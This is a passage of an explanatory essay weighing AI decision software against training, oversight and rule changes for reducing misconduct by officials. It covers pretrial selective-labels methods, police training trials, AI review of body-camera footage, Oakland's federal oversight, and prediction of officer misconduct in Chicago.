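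If the clerks are honest, AI approval has the lowest total. A vendor could truthfully say that it saves the city $400,000 a year compared with doing nothing, but it saves $100,000 compared with rotation and spot checks, and only $70,000 compared with the simple rule.

The only change in the last column is that the clerks who enter the data now take bribes to falsify it. This adds four percentage points to the rate of wrong decisions under both the simple rule and AI approval, but only one point where the engineer checks the software's files and none where officials study the plans themselves. Rotation with spot checks moves from fourth place to first. AI approval is now no better than doing nothing, and the simple rule is worse.

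The best option also changes under other assumptions. If the clerks are honest but each wrong decision does $3,000 of harm, AI with spot checks is best, at $1.04 million compared with $1.2 million for AI approval. In a town with 1,000 applications a year, the same costs and a tenth of the created harms, the simple rule is best at $85,000, while AI approval costs $285,000, nearly three times as much as doing nothing.

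Real estimates of bribery are rarely precise enough to base the choice on a $40,000 difference. Before choosing, this city should find out whether its clerks are honest, because that matters more than another point of software accuracy.

### Time and scale

Yearly totals leave out the time a remedy takes to start. Suppose the clerks are honest and rotation can begin at once, but the software takes two years to build. Over five years, rotation with spot checks totals $3.5 million. Doing nothing for two years and then using AI approval for three totals $3.8 million, and AI doesn't catch up until the eighth year. Rotating officials while the software is being built, then switching to AI, totals $3.2 million, less than either. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a similar trade-off for agencies that help people in need. Further observation improves predictions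 but uses up time in which the agency could have stepped in early.

The benefits of both remedies also fade over time. If builders gradually learn how to influence the rotating officials, and the rate of wrong decisions rises by one percentage point a year, rotation is no better than doing nothing by the fourth year. Software also gets worse at the task as building methods change and applicants discover what it overlooks. Results from the first six months are therefore weak evidence for either remedy. US federal agencies must assess the performance and effects of high-impact AI throughout its use, according to the National Law Review, and reforms should be assessed for just as long.

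Some remedies are easier to undo than others. The city can cancel a rota within a week, but once its experienced examiners have left, abandoning the software means hiring and training replacements. It is probably worth keeping some examiners during a trial, even though this makes the AI look more expensive.

One fault in a program can affect every case it handles, so an agency should look at the worst plausible year as well as the average. Suppose software gets 2% of permits wrong in most years, but each year has a one-in-twenty chance of a bad update that raises the rate to 22%. The expected rate is 3%, the same as for a program that is wrong 3% of the time every year. In the bad year, though, 2,200 of 10,000 applicants get a wrong decision, and the appeals office has staff for only a few hundred. Narayanan cites the Netherlands, where an automated system for accusing people of welfare fraud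 led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. He traces harms of this kind to flawed data and the lack of any appeal, so an institutional safeguard might have limited the damage. People can also repeat one fault across thousands of cases if they follow a corrupt chief or an unlawful instruction.

### Whose errors count

Three hundred wrong permit decisions could be approvals of unsafe buildings, which harm tenants and neighbours, or refusals of sound plans, which harm the applicants. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives figures for such a choice in medicine. Under one policy, doctors decided all but the highest-risk cases, and the hospital admitted 99.7% of patients who would suffer an adverse event and 77% of those who would not. Under another, the software decided 86% of cases, and the hospital admitted 97.4% of the first group and 53.6%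 of the second.

Out of 1,000 patients who need a bed and 1,000 who don't, the more automated policy sends home 26 of those who need a bed, rather than 3, and avoids 234 needless admissions. It makes fewer errors in total, but whether it does less harm depends on how much worse it is to send home a patient in danger than to admit one needlessly, and on how many patients of each kind arrive.

A fixed order of priority can also spread losses unevenly when supply falls, as Moon and Guha show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026). In an invented example, 200 families need housing, half of them urgently. Group A has 80 urgent families and 20 others, and group B has 20 urgent families and 80 others. With 150 homes, the city houses every urgent family and draws lots among the rest, so 90 families in group A get a home and 60 in group B. With only 100 homes, 80 families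 in group A get one and 20 in group B. Group A has lost a ninth of its homes and group B two thirds, although the city treated equally urgent families alike. Reserving half of the 100 homes for urgent families and half for the others would give each group 50, but it would also leave 50 urgent families without a home. Replacing a clerk with a program that applies the same order of priority wouldn't change the split.

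The count of errors may be skewed. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that courts judge risk scores against records of rearrest, which reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes. Correcting for that bias can then look like a loss of accuracy when it isn't one. The permit office would have the same problem if it judged its software against complaints, since tenants in some districts may be afraid to complain or not know how. Checking a random sample of files from every district would give it a fairer count.

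## How can anyone know what would have happened otherwise?

When a court jails someone before trial, nobody can check afterward whether he would have missed a hearing, because he was in a cell and could not miss one. A refused permit is easier to review, since the office can take the plans out of the file and check them again. These unknown outcomes in pretrial cases affect any comparison of judges with software, and many comparisons of judges before and after a reform.

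### What jail hides

Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether the defendant may go home to await trial, often on condition that he leaves money, called bail, with the court. The court learns whether he would come back only if he goes home. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A "label" is a machine-learning term for a recorded outcome, and these labels are selective because the judges' decisions determine which of them exist. The outcome also depends on whether the defendant pays the bail, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes.

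Missing outcomes can create a lot of uncertainty. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, examined about 569,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. Of these defendants, 72% were released before trial, and 15% of those missed a court date. The other 159,000 were jailed, so the data can't show whether they would have come to court if released. If everyone had been released, the share of all defendants missing court would have been 11% if all of the jailed defendants had turned up, and 39% if none had. The released defendants are a poor guide to the jailed ones, since 41% of the released had missed court in the past, compared with 79% of the jailed.

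This problem affects only half of the comparison between software and people. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025), a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes helping a small-loans company test a program against its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, the company could check the repayment record to see which was right. This makes it easy to test a program that is stricter than the staff. A more generous program is hard to test, because there is no repayment record for loans the officers refused.

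The simplest way to estimate what a jailed defendant would have done if released is to assume he would have behaved like a released defendant of the same age, with the same charge and criminal record. That assumption fails if the judge acted on something the file leaves out, such as a threat shouted in the courtroom or parents who promised to bring their son back. Software trained on released defendants has the same weakness. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such software estimates how likely a person is to miss court given that a judge thought him safe enough to release, rather than how likely any defendant is to miss court.

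### Lenient judges as a source of evidence

Some judges release more people than others. If courts assign cases to judges at random, lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed, which reveals some of the missing outcomes.

Suppose lenient and strict judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 90, of whom 14 miss court. The strict judges release 80, of whom 11 miss court. Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with the 90 defendants the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known. The software ranks these 90 by predicted risk and hypothetically jails the ten riskiest. If five of those ten missed court, nine absences remain among the other 80. The strict judges also released 80 but had 11 absences, so the software chose which extra ten to jail better than they did.

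Contraction requires that defendants be assigned to judges by chance. In New York, Rambachan and Ludwig checked that lenient and strict judges in the same courtroom and shift saw similar defendants. A court where clerks send violent cases to a trusted judge would fail that check. Contraction also assumes that a defendant behaves the same way whichever judge releases him, which may be untrue if a strict judge's warning frightens people into turning up for court.

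Even when both assumptions hold, contraction can't assess a program that releases more people than the most lenient judge does. It also tests the software only on people the lenient judges released, because the ten they jailed stay in jail throughout. Software working alone might have freed some of those ten and lost the benefit of whatever the judges had noticed.

The method works outside courts, though the assumptions change with the job. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) applied it to salespeople deciding when to give up on a call. The study took calls by the staff least inclined to quit and simulated ending the least promising ones. This assumes that staying on the line reveals whether the customer will buy but doesn't influence it, which is a strong assumption because a salesperson's job is to persuade.

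### Bounds and trials

A more cautious approach is to calculate the best and worst cases, known as bounds. In the invented court, the lenient judges saw 14 absences and jailed ten people whose behaviour is unknown, so between 14 and 24 of any 100 similar defendants would miss court if released. The strict judges saw 11 absences among the people they released, so the other 3 to 13 would have come from the 20 people they jailed. Without the lenient judges' results, the range would have been 0 to 20. Bounds still depend on cases being assigned to judges by chance, but they don't require anyone to guess what a judge privately knew. They may, however, be too wide to settle the question.

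A randomised trial can do better for decision aids. Suppose chance determines whether a judge sees a risk score. Without the score, she releases 80 of 100 defendants and 11 miss court. With it, she releases 82 of another 100 and 12 miss court. Let U be the unknown number in each hundred who would miss court if released. Without the score, she jails 20 people, of whom U − 11 would have missed court, so she jails 31 − U needlessly. With the score, she jails 18, of whom U − 12 would have missed court, so she jails 30 − U needlessly. Whatever U is, she jails one fewer person needlessly when she sees the score, and one more defendant misses court.

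This cancelling-out is one of the main results in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The paper's trial found that a risk score did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate. The cancelling-out requires that one case doesn't affect another. If a judge learned from the scores and applied the lesson to cases without them, the score would look less useful than it is.

When software decides alone, the unknown number doesn't cancel out. D'Amour explains that the uncertainty comes from the people whom the judges jailed but the software would have freed. The trial reduces this uncertainty by combining outcomes from both halves, which gives tighter bounds than using only the most lenient set of decisions. A trial could remove it entirely only if a court let the software release people or released some at random.

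Sometimes it is possible to show that an existing program could be improved without knowing the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives a way to check for this. When the check shows that improvement is possible, the method builds a replacement that is more accurate for both groups being compared, without widening the gap between their selection rates. This could help a regulator deciding whether a less discriminatory program exists. But the method compares one program with another, so it doesn't show whether either is better than the staff, and the October 2026 draft doesn't apply it to real cases yet.

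### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to work out what software would do in a court. The researchers used New York City records from 2008 to 2013, covering some 758,000 cases in which a judge had to decide on release. They trained a program on released defendants to predict who would miss court, based on age, current charge and criminal record. They then simulated a rule that jails people in order of predicted risk. They had to estimate outcomes for defendants whom the judges had jailed, and used the near-random assignment of judges to test whether those estimates were misleading.

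If the rule had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. If it had instead kept crime at the same level, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. "Crime" here means missing court, the risk New York law told judges to consider. Judges might reasonably care about other things too, such as violence or racial inequality. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, and the rule could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

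These are large effects, and the study remains a model of how to reason about missing outcomes. But it is a simulation, and no judge freed or jailed anyone on the program's advice. It assumes judges would always follow the program, which Rambachan and Ludwig, working with the same records, call a thought exercise because judges would still have the final word. It can't show how people would respond to the program, such as whether prosecutors would learn which charges raise a score and file more of them. New York also changed its bail law in 2019. And the study compares software with the judges as they were, rather than with the same judges after a reform or with a simple points rule. Risk scores already in use face all these problems and provide a separate test.

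### Was the judge mistaken?

A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged him, or she may know something that isn't in the file, or care about something besides missed hearings. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for telling mistakes from the other two explanations.

Suppose a judge frees some older defendants with long records, and 40% of them miss court. She jails other older defendants with short records, of whom at most 25% would have missed court, by the bounds from lenient judges. If she accepts a 40% risk for one group, she has no consistent reason to reject a 25% risk for the other. Something she noticed in the courtroom can't explain the inconsistency, because these are the rates among the people she actually freed and jailed after using everything she knew.

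The argument assumes that a long record matters to the judge only as a sign of risk. The test has to assume this about some recorded facts, because otherwise her preferences could explain any pattern of decisions. Such an assumption fails if, say, she hates jailing parents of young children and those parents are also more likely to miss court. Her compassionate decisions might then look like mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore repeated the test while allowing judges' preferences to depend on a defendant's race, age or type of charge.

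They applied it to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes. About half failed the test before the researchers corrected for the chance that some would fail by luck. The judges who failed treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all concerned defendants in the riskiest or safest fifth, and the researchers found no inconsistency when they tested only the cases in between.

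That pattern weakens the case for replacing judges entirely. Rambachan found that using software only where the mistakes occur was at least as good as present practice. When Rambachan and Ludwig simulated giving software all the cases of the judges who made those mistakes, the result depended on how much harm they assumed a needless jailing does. Over a broad middle range of values, software brought no improvement or made the worst plausible result worse. A reformer could act on the same finding without buying software to make decisions, for example by requiring a second judge to review any decision to jail someone in the safest fifth.

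### When the suspects keep the records

Missed court dates are at least fairly easy to record. Misconduct is harder, because the institution under suspicion often keeps the records. A police force logs complaints against its own officers, and a tax office decides which of its inspectors' files to reopen. So the record has two parts:

recorded misconduct = true misconduct + recording error

The error is negative when the force ignores a beating and positive when it records a false accusation. The equation is adapted from *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), where the measured outcome is the outcome of interest plus measurement error.

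If the error is unrelated to anything the software uses, it mostly makes predictions less precise. If the error is related to something the software uses, such as an officer's district, it can make predictions systematically wrong. Suppose that officers in two districts each commit ten assaults a year. In the north, an outside office takes complaints and records eight, an error of −2. In the south, complainants have to see the officers' own sergeant, who records two, an error of −8. A program that uses each officer's district will predict four times as much misconduct in the north. The predicted difference comes from how complaints are handled rather than how officers behave, but the program will still score well in any test that uses the same records.

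A larger sample from the same source would make the estimates of eight and two more precise, but would leave the error of six between them. Extra facts about each officer can even do harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that leaving neighbourhood out of a criminal risk score may make it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime, because where the police patrol affects who gets arrested. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, describe how this can create a loop in which more patrols lead to more recorded crime, which then justifies more patrols.

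Biased decisions don't always produce biased software, however. Suppose that judges release Black defendants only if they are safer than the white defendants they release. The released Black defendants will then miss court less often, and a program trained on these outcomes may favour Black defendants. Rambachan and colleagues report that this reversal holds under fairly general conditions when prejudice affects only whose outcomes appear in the data. Rambachan and Roth (2019) report in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the bias does carry over if the program learns to imitate the human decisions, or if it counts everyone the officials passed over as a case where nothing happened. A police force would make the second mistake if it treated every unsearched driver as carrying nothing illegal. Fabricated evidence is worse because it makes the recorded outcome false.

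Researchers can find recording error by comparing an institution's records with evidence it doesn't control. The surprise road tests in Delhi did this for driving licences, and researchers have looked for recording error in Chicago's police data. An agency could check a sample of its complaint files against hospital records, lawsuits or footage held by an outside body. These sources are also incomplete, since some victims never see a doctor or a lawyer.

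### Reforms need the same proof

Recording error can make a good reform look bad. If a city opens an independent complaints office, people who now expect someone to listen may file twice as many complaints, even as brutality falls. If a chief discourages complaints, the count may fall while brutality rises. Anyone who judges by the count alone would wrongly conclude that the office made policing worse and the chief made it better.

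Departments also choose whether to reform. A police chief who volunteers her force for new training probably cares about the problem already, and may also be disciplining officers more firmly and hiring more carefully. Comparing her force with one that declined the training would mix the effects of the training with the effects of those other changes. If more forces volunteer than the trainers can serve, choosing among them by lottery solves this problem, though the result then applies only to forces that want the training.

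Timing also misleads people. Suppose a police force receives about 100 complaints in a normal year, but bad luck pushes the count to 130. The newspapers notice, the mayor orders a reform, and the next year there are 100 complaints. The reform appears to have cut complaints by 23%, although doing nothing would have had the same result. Scandals prompt cities to buy AI systems as well as to order reforms, so a before-and-after comparison makes both look more effective than they are. It is better to compare the force with similar forces that had an equally bad year and changed nothing.

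Published research is also biased, because journals are more likely to publish successes. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined small changes, such as clearer letters and reminders, that governments use to get people to act. In trials published in academic journals, these changes raised the share of people who acted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Across all the trials run by two large "nudge units", including unpublished ones, the average was 1.4 points. Selective publication explained a large part of the difference.

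In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson argues that most criminal-justice interventions show little lasting effect when researchers test them rigorously. She thinks the pressures that shaped people's lives before a programme usually push them back afterwards, small changes rarely set off large ones, and programmes that succeed in one place often fail in another. Hawaii's HOPE probation scheme, which punished each violation quickly with a few days in jail, fits this account. An early trial found far fewer arrests among participants, but a later trial in four other states found no such improvement overall.

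Some interventions do have lasting effects. When Aaron Chalfin and colleagues put bright lights in randomly chosen public housing developments in New York, serious outdoor crime at night fell by about a third, and a follow-up found that the benefit lasted for years. A trial with few participants can miss a modest but worthwhile effect, so a null result doesn't prove that a programme did nothing. Researchers also find it easier to randomise a course or a reminder than a change in the law or in who can dismiss a police officer. Stevenson accepts this limit and makes her claim only about interventions small enough to test well.

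Her evidence is a good reason to distrust a reform that rests on one impressive trial. It is weaker evidence about misconduct by officials, because many of the programmes she discusses try to change the lives of offenders, and a court has much less daily influence over offenders than a police force has over its own staff. Her evidence also doesn't favour AI, because adding a risk score to an otherwise unchanged court is the kind of small intervention she has in mind. A vendor who promises a large and lasting effect should have to show it in more than one place.

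## What has reduced police misconduct: training, oversight or AI?

Megan Stevenson argues that small interventions rarely change much. A short course for Chicago police officers is at least a partial exception, because it changed their behavior for some months. The evidence is patchier for other police reforms and for AI, which in policing has mostly been used to monitor or rank officers and seldom to replace them.

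### Sixteen hours in a Chicago classroom

*A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) describes a randomised trial with 2,070 officers, nearly a fifth of Chicago's police force. The researchers thought some needless force comes from hurried thinking under stress, which discipline and tighter rules don't address. For example, an officer in a dark alley might see something glint in a shouting man's hand, assume it is a gun and draw his own, when it may be a phone. Another might see a teenager throw a bottle into the street and run, then chase him and arrest him for obstruction, though the boy may have run only because he was frightened. If the officers honestly misread what they saw, these are errors and not misconduct.

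The course, called Sit-D, consisted of four four-hour sessions. It taught officers to recognise stressful situations and the mental habits that go with them, such as assuming the worst or taking a stranger's behaviour personally. Officers then practised separating what they had seen from what they had assumed, and looking for facts that might prove them wrong.

Over the next four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less than the comparison group and made 23% fewer discretionary arrests, on charges such as disorderly conduct where an officer can usually settle the matter another way. Arrests of Black people fell by 11% and arrests of white people did not change, although the course did not focus on race. An index of officers' traffic stops, citations, warrants and gun recoveries did not fall, which suggests that they did not produce these results by avoiding work. Trained officers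 also took fewer days off for injuries. The trial can't show whether the course reduced shootings, because the whole sample had only 20 incidents of lethal force in a year.

Police officers write their own force reports, but the other results make it unlikely that reports fell only because officers reported less of the force they used. Arrests are hard to leave off the record, and the researchers also tested officers after four months with simulators and written scenarios. Trained officers thought of more explanations for a person's behaviour, remembered more facts that contradicted their first impression, and adjusted more readily as a scene changed.

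Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. From the fifth month on, Dube and colleagues could no longer detect a reduction in force, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Discretionary arrests were still lower in months five to eight, though that result is weaker after adjusting for the number of tests the researchers ran. They expect officers to need refresher courses.

The course cost between $807 and $864 per officer. The researchers estimate that fewer injuries saved $1,062 per officer, so the course may have saved more than it cost, even without counting the value of the arrests and blows it prevented.

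### Other courses

In another approach, a supervisor goes over a recent case with an officer, asking what the officer was thinking at each point. Emily Owens and colleagues tested this in a 2018 trial. In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) say that use of force fell by as much as 50% after six weeks and arrests fell by about a sixth, with no detectable change in citizens' complaints. The figure for force should be treated with caution because Dube and colleagues, who praise the same trial for its effect on arrests, say they know of no earlier large randomised trial of police training that significantly reduced force.

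Procedural-justice training teaches officers to let people speak, explain their decisions and show respect. Dube and colleagues consider the evidence for it substantial. In a 40-street trial reported by the Arizona Daily Star, trained officers behaved more respectfully, and their streets had fewer arrests and less crime. The crime result matters most here because police chiefs often worry that gentler policing will let crime rise.

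Implicit-bias training, which tries to make officers aware of stereotypes they don't know they hold, has done worse. Many departments use it, but Dube and colleagues conclude that it appears ineffective, citing a 2020 evaluation in New York by Robert Worden and colleagues and a later study. They suggest that interrupting a hasty judgement may be easier than changing the attitude behind it. The fall in arrests of Black people in their own study fits that explanation, though they didn't test their training against implicit-bias training.

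De-escalation training teaches officers to calm a confrontation. *Can De-escalation Training Reduce Use of Force and Injuries to Citizens* (Orosco, White and Watts, 2025) reports that trained officers in Tempe, Arizona, were less likely to injure people when they used force, and were at no greater risk themselves. Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, a researcher on another trial complains that hardly anyone had checked whether officers used the skills they learned. Without that check, researchers can't tell whether a trial failed because the technique doesn't work or because officers didn't use it.

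### Cameras that nobody watches

Trials have had mixed results on whether body-worn cameras reduce police misconduct. In theory, cameras should work even on an officer who means to do wrong, because they raise the chance that he gets caught. In an early trial by Barak Ariel and colleagues, officers used less force on shifts with cameras, but complaints did not change significantly. In Phoenix, complaints fell and the use of force rose, according to *Body-worn Cameras* from CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to evaluated programmes. In London, teams with cameras had 33% fewer allegations per officer. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a systematic review of such studies that found no clear or consistent effect on most behaviour.

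One likely reason is that officers know nobody will watch most of the footage. In London's year-long trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. Watching it all would take six or seven people working full time for a year. At the same rate, watching the footage from the roughly 20,000 cameras the force then planned to buy would take more than 160 people. Forces therefore tend to review footage only after a complaint or a serious incident.

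Truleo, an American company, sells software that automatically searches police recordings for events such as frisks and uses of force, and rates how professionally officers speak. This is AI monitoring, since officers still make every decision. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (*Criminology*, 2026) reports randomised trials of AI review in two large American agencies and calls the results "mixed but positive". In one agency, which was under a consent decree (a court-approved agreement to reform), officers had fewer encounters that fell below professional standards. In the other, which had no outside oversight, the number of poor encounters did not clearly fall, but officers had more highly professional ones.

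NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) had already named the agencies as the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. Incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language among 220 Aurora officers fell by 57% over six months, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. Professional behaviour among 180 Richland County deputies rose by 82%, according to a publicity text from the Stirm Group.

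A smaller trial in Arizona, reported in *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, had weaker results. Researchers randomly assigned officers in Apache Junction and Casa Grande to work with or without Truleo for six months. Officers with Truleo earned more high ratings for professionalism, but the difference could have been due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction, but the combined result for both towns depended on how the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

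In Arizona, Truleo's own software produced the professionalism ratings. That's a serious weakness, because an officer who learns which words lower his score can stop using them without treating anyone better. Use of force is a more convincing measure, but the evidence on it comes mainly from one small town. Cleaner language still benefits the people who would have heard the insults, but it would take separate evidence to show that less swearing means less brutality.

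Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded both research teams and gave the Arizona one $501,238. As far as the grant records show, Truleo did not pay for the research. But the company has made much larger claims than the trials support. Neither team tested whether the software could prevent a killing by police, yet Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, told Fox News that it "would prevent something like" the fatal beating of Tyre Nichols by Memphis police, because commanders would have seen the officers' professionalism decline.

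Aurora chose not to renew its one-year, $250,000 contract for the software and had stopped using it by the time the results came out. At Chicago's prices, the same money would have put about 300 officers through Sit-D. The trials measured different things, so we can't tell from their percentages which would have been the better purchase. But Aurora's experience does show that AI monitoring, like an inspectorate, depends on a city's willingness to keep paying for it and using it.

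### Can software read the footage?

An AI reviewer also has to identify correctly what happens in the footage. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) describes a test with 185 hours of public recordings from three states and the District of Columbia. Students noted when an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help, and the researchers compared the answers of 12 AI models with these notes. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The paper itself, *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), reports that even the best models had trouble recognising a drawn weapon.

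Those models included GPT 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the researchers didn't test the specialised products that police departments buy. Mustafa and Husain tested more recent systems on 27 British recordings. The strongest system, which combined several models, still attributed 27.7% of remarks to the wrong speaker, and the footage did not support 13.6% of the events it reported. The recordings totalled only 118 minutes and leaned towards dramatic incidents, so the rates may differ on a routine shift. Speaker errors are serious in a system that scores language, because an officer could get a bad rating for a driver's swearing.

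Such mistakes matter less if the software only chooses which recordings a person should watch. Researchers tried this in New York, where auditors look for stops that officers never documented. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that, with the help of language models, reviewers could find more than half of the undocumented stops by watching a quarter of the usual footage. That is about twice as many as they would find by watching a random quarter. The method would still miss up to half of the undocumented stops, which is too many for a full audit.

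### Twenty-three years of oversight in Oakland

The police department in Oakland, California, spent 23 years under federal court oversight, a much heavier remedy than a course or a camera. In 2000 a rookie officer reported that colleagues known as the Riders were beating people, planting evidence and writing false reports. The city settled with 119 plaintiffs, 118 of them Black, for nearly $11 million. A federal court required dozens of reforms and put the department under an outside monitor in 2003. In May 2026 the monitor found that the department had met all 51 requirements for the first time, according to AP's *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). By September the department was again finishing too few serious misconduct investigations within 180 days, but the judge ended the oversight that month.

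These requirements mostly describe how a department should work. Meeting them is good evidence that procedures changed but weaker evidence that officers treated people better.

The best-known figure on conduct is a 43% fall in stops of Black drivers, reported by psychologists at Stanford University whom the plaintiffs' lawyers and the monitor had brought in. *When the Cruiser Lights Come On* (Hetey, Hamedani and colleagues, 2024) explains how the fall came about. The team examined 28,000 stops from 2013 and 2014 and found that about 60% were of Black people, who made up 28% of the population. Officers replied that they were following intelligence, such as a witness's description of a suspect. Nobody had counted how many stops were based on intelligence, but officers guessed that 85% to 99% were.

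So the department added a question to the form officers complete for each stop, asking whether the stop was "intelligence-led" and, if so, what the source was. The question made officers think before they pulled someone over, and it gave supervisors an answer to check. About 20% of stops turned out to be intelligence-led, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the share reached as high as 50% within three years. In the year after the change, total stops fell from about 32,000 to under 20,000, while crime kept falling.

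This is an impressive change for one extra question, but several things could explain it. The study compares one city before and after, with no comparison group. The East Bay Express reported in *New Data from Stanford University* that a new chief had arrived promising to reduce profiling. The department was also training officers and pressing them to make fewer stops. Jennifer Eberhardt, who helped design the reform, credits "new policies and trainings" in *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland's Police Reform Offers New Hope* (2026), which is fairer than crediting the question alone.

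Total stops also fell by nearly 40%, so most of the change came from police making fewer stops overall. If Black people still made up 60% of those stopped before the question, a 43% drop would have left them at about 55%. Police pulled over far fewer Black drivers, but the disparity shrank only slightly.

Officers also fill in the forms themselves, so some of the missing stops may have happened without a form, especially once the form included an awkward question. The undocumented stops in New York show that this can happen. They also suggest a use for AI other than replacing or ranking officers. Researchers can use it to measure from recordings whether a reform worked, instead of relying on officers' own accounts.

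The Stanford team did something similar with officers' speech. In nearly a thousand traffic stops, they found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers, even after allowing for the offence, the place and the outcome of the stop. The whole department had taken a procedural-justice course a few years earlier, and Hetey and colleagues note how far the officers' speech was from its principles. ZME Science's *How AI analysis of millions of hours of body cam footage could reform the police* reports that the department and the researchers then wrote a course on respectful language, and that after it officers more often reassured drivers and explained why they had stopped them.

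Software used for measurement needs checking too. *Artificial intelligence in police research* tested TrustStat, a commercial product, on recordings from a randomised training trial that people had already scored by hand. The software had no information about which officers had taken the course. This design is sensible because a vendor's ratings can be compared with human ones before a department relies on them.

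### Removing the encounter

Making fewer traffic stops gives police fewer opportunities to beat drivers. Since a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, American police have been allowed to use a minor traffic violation as a pretext for stopping someone they suspect of something else, and nearly every driver eventually commits a violation. San Francisco restricted such stops. *S.F. police stopping drivers for minor violations far less after policy change* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) describes a report that found less use of force in traffic stops and no rise in crime. A separate study, which its author summarised in Inquest, found that weekly pretext stops of Latino drivers immediately fell by 68%, and that police found no fewer drugs or guns.

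Some rules work less well. LAist's *LAPD keeps stopping Black Angelenos at higher rates* (2026) reports that police in Los Angeles still stop Black residents at higher rates despite a state law meant to curb profiling, and that many of these stops end without a ticket or an arrest. A ban on stopping cars for a particular fault is probably easier to enforce than a ban on profiling, because a supervisor can see from the record that an officer stopped someone over a licence plate, but not whether race influenced the decision.

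Speed cameras are a real case of replacing officers with machines, though a simple one that needs little or no AI. The camera measures a car's speed and the car's owner gets a ticket, so no officer chooses whom to pull over or has the chance to insult, search or hit the driver. Oakland has installed these cameras, and *Oakland's ticket-issuing speed cameras slowing down drivers, city says* (Lee, 2026) reports the city's claim that drivers have slowed down. The city owns the cameras, and its claim concerns road safety, not police conduct.

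The cameras would reduce misconduct only if officers then made fewer stops. If officers keep pulling people over for broken lights, the city has added tickets without reducing the risky encounters. San Francisco reduced those encounters with a rule alone. Cameras, however, let a city keep enforcing the speed limit while it withdraws officers from the job, which a rule against stops can't do by itself. But few police tasks are this simple, and a camera can't decide, for example, whether a man with something in his hand is dangerous.

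### Predicting which officers will offend

Many people think a few bad officers commit most police misconduct, and Dube and colleagues cite an estimate that 2% of officers commit half of it. AI might identify those officers early. Stoddard and colleagues built a model to do this while helping the Chicago police set up a warning system that a consent decree required.

The researchers used records on 12,000 to 13,000 officers a year from 2010 to 2018, covering complaints, uses of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. The program combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects the mistakes of those before it. It estimates each officer's chance of on-duty misconduct in the next two years. The researchers defined this misconduct as a complaint that investigators upheld over matters such as excessive force, an unlawful search or bribery. They tested the program only on officers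 whose records they had not used to train it.

The riskiest 1% of officers were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit such misconduct, but only 12.3% of them did. The riskiest 5% included about 22% of the officers who later had an upheld complaint. In a typical year, the force had about 12,640 officers, of whom some 240 would have an upheld complaint in the next two years. Flagging the riskiest 5% would mean flagging 632 officers, including about 53 of the 240.

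This is consistent with the idea that 2% of officers cause half the trouble, because that estimate is made after the fact. Only 1.9% of Chicago's officers had any upheld on-duty complaint in a two-year period, so by definition they accounted for all such complaints. Identifying those officers beforehand is harder.

The same difficulty limits what a department can gain by firing people. In a 2021 study of how many complaints a city could prevent by removing a few "bad apples", Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan found that the highest-risk officers account for only a modest share of misconduct, and Stoddard and colleagues confirm this. By a rough calculation from the Chicago figures, if the city dismissed all 632 flagged officers and hired average ones, about 12 of the replacements would have an upheld complaint, compared with 53 of the officers they replaced. That would reduce the total by 17%,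 but about 580 of the people dismissed would not have had an upheld complaint in those two years. Some of them may still have committed misconduct, since investigators upheld only about 3% of on-duty complaints.

### Misconduct, or only its record?

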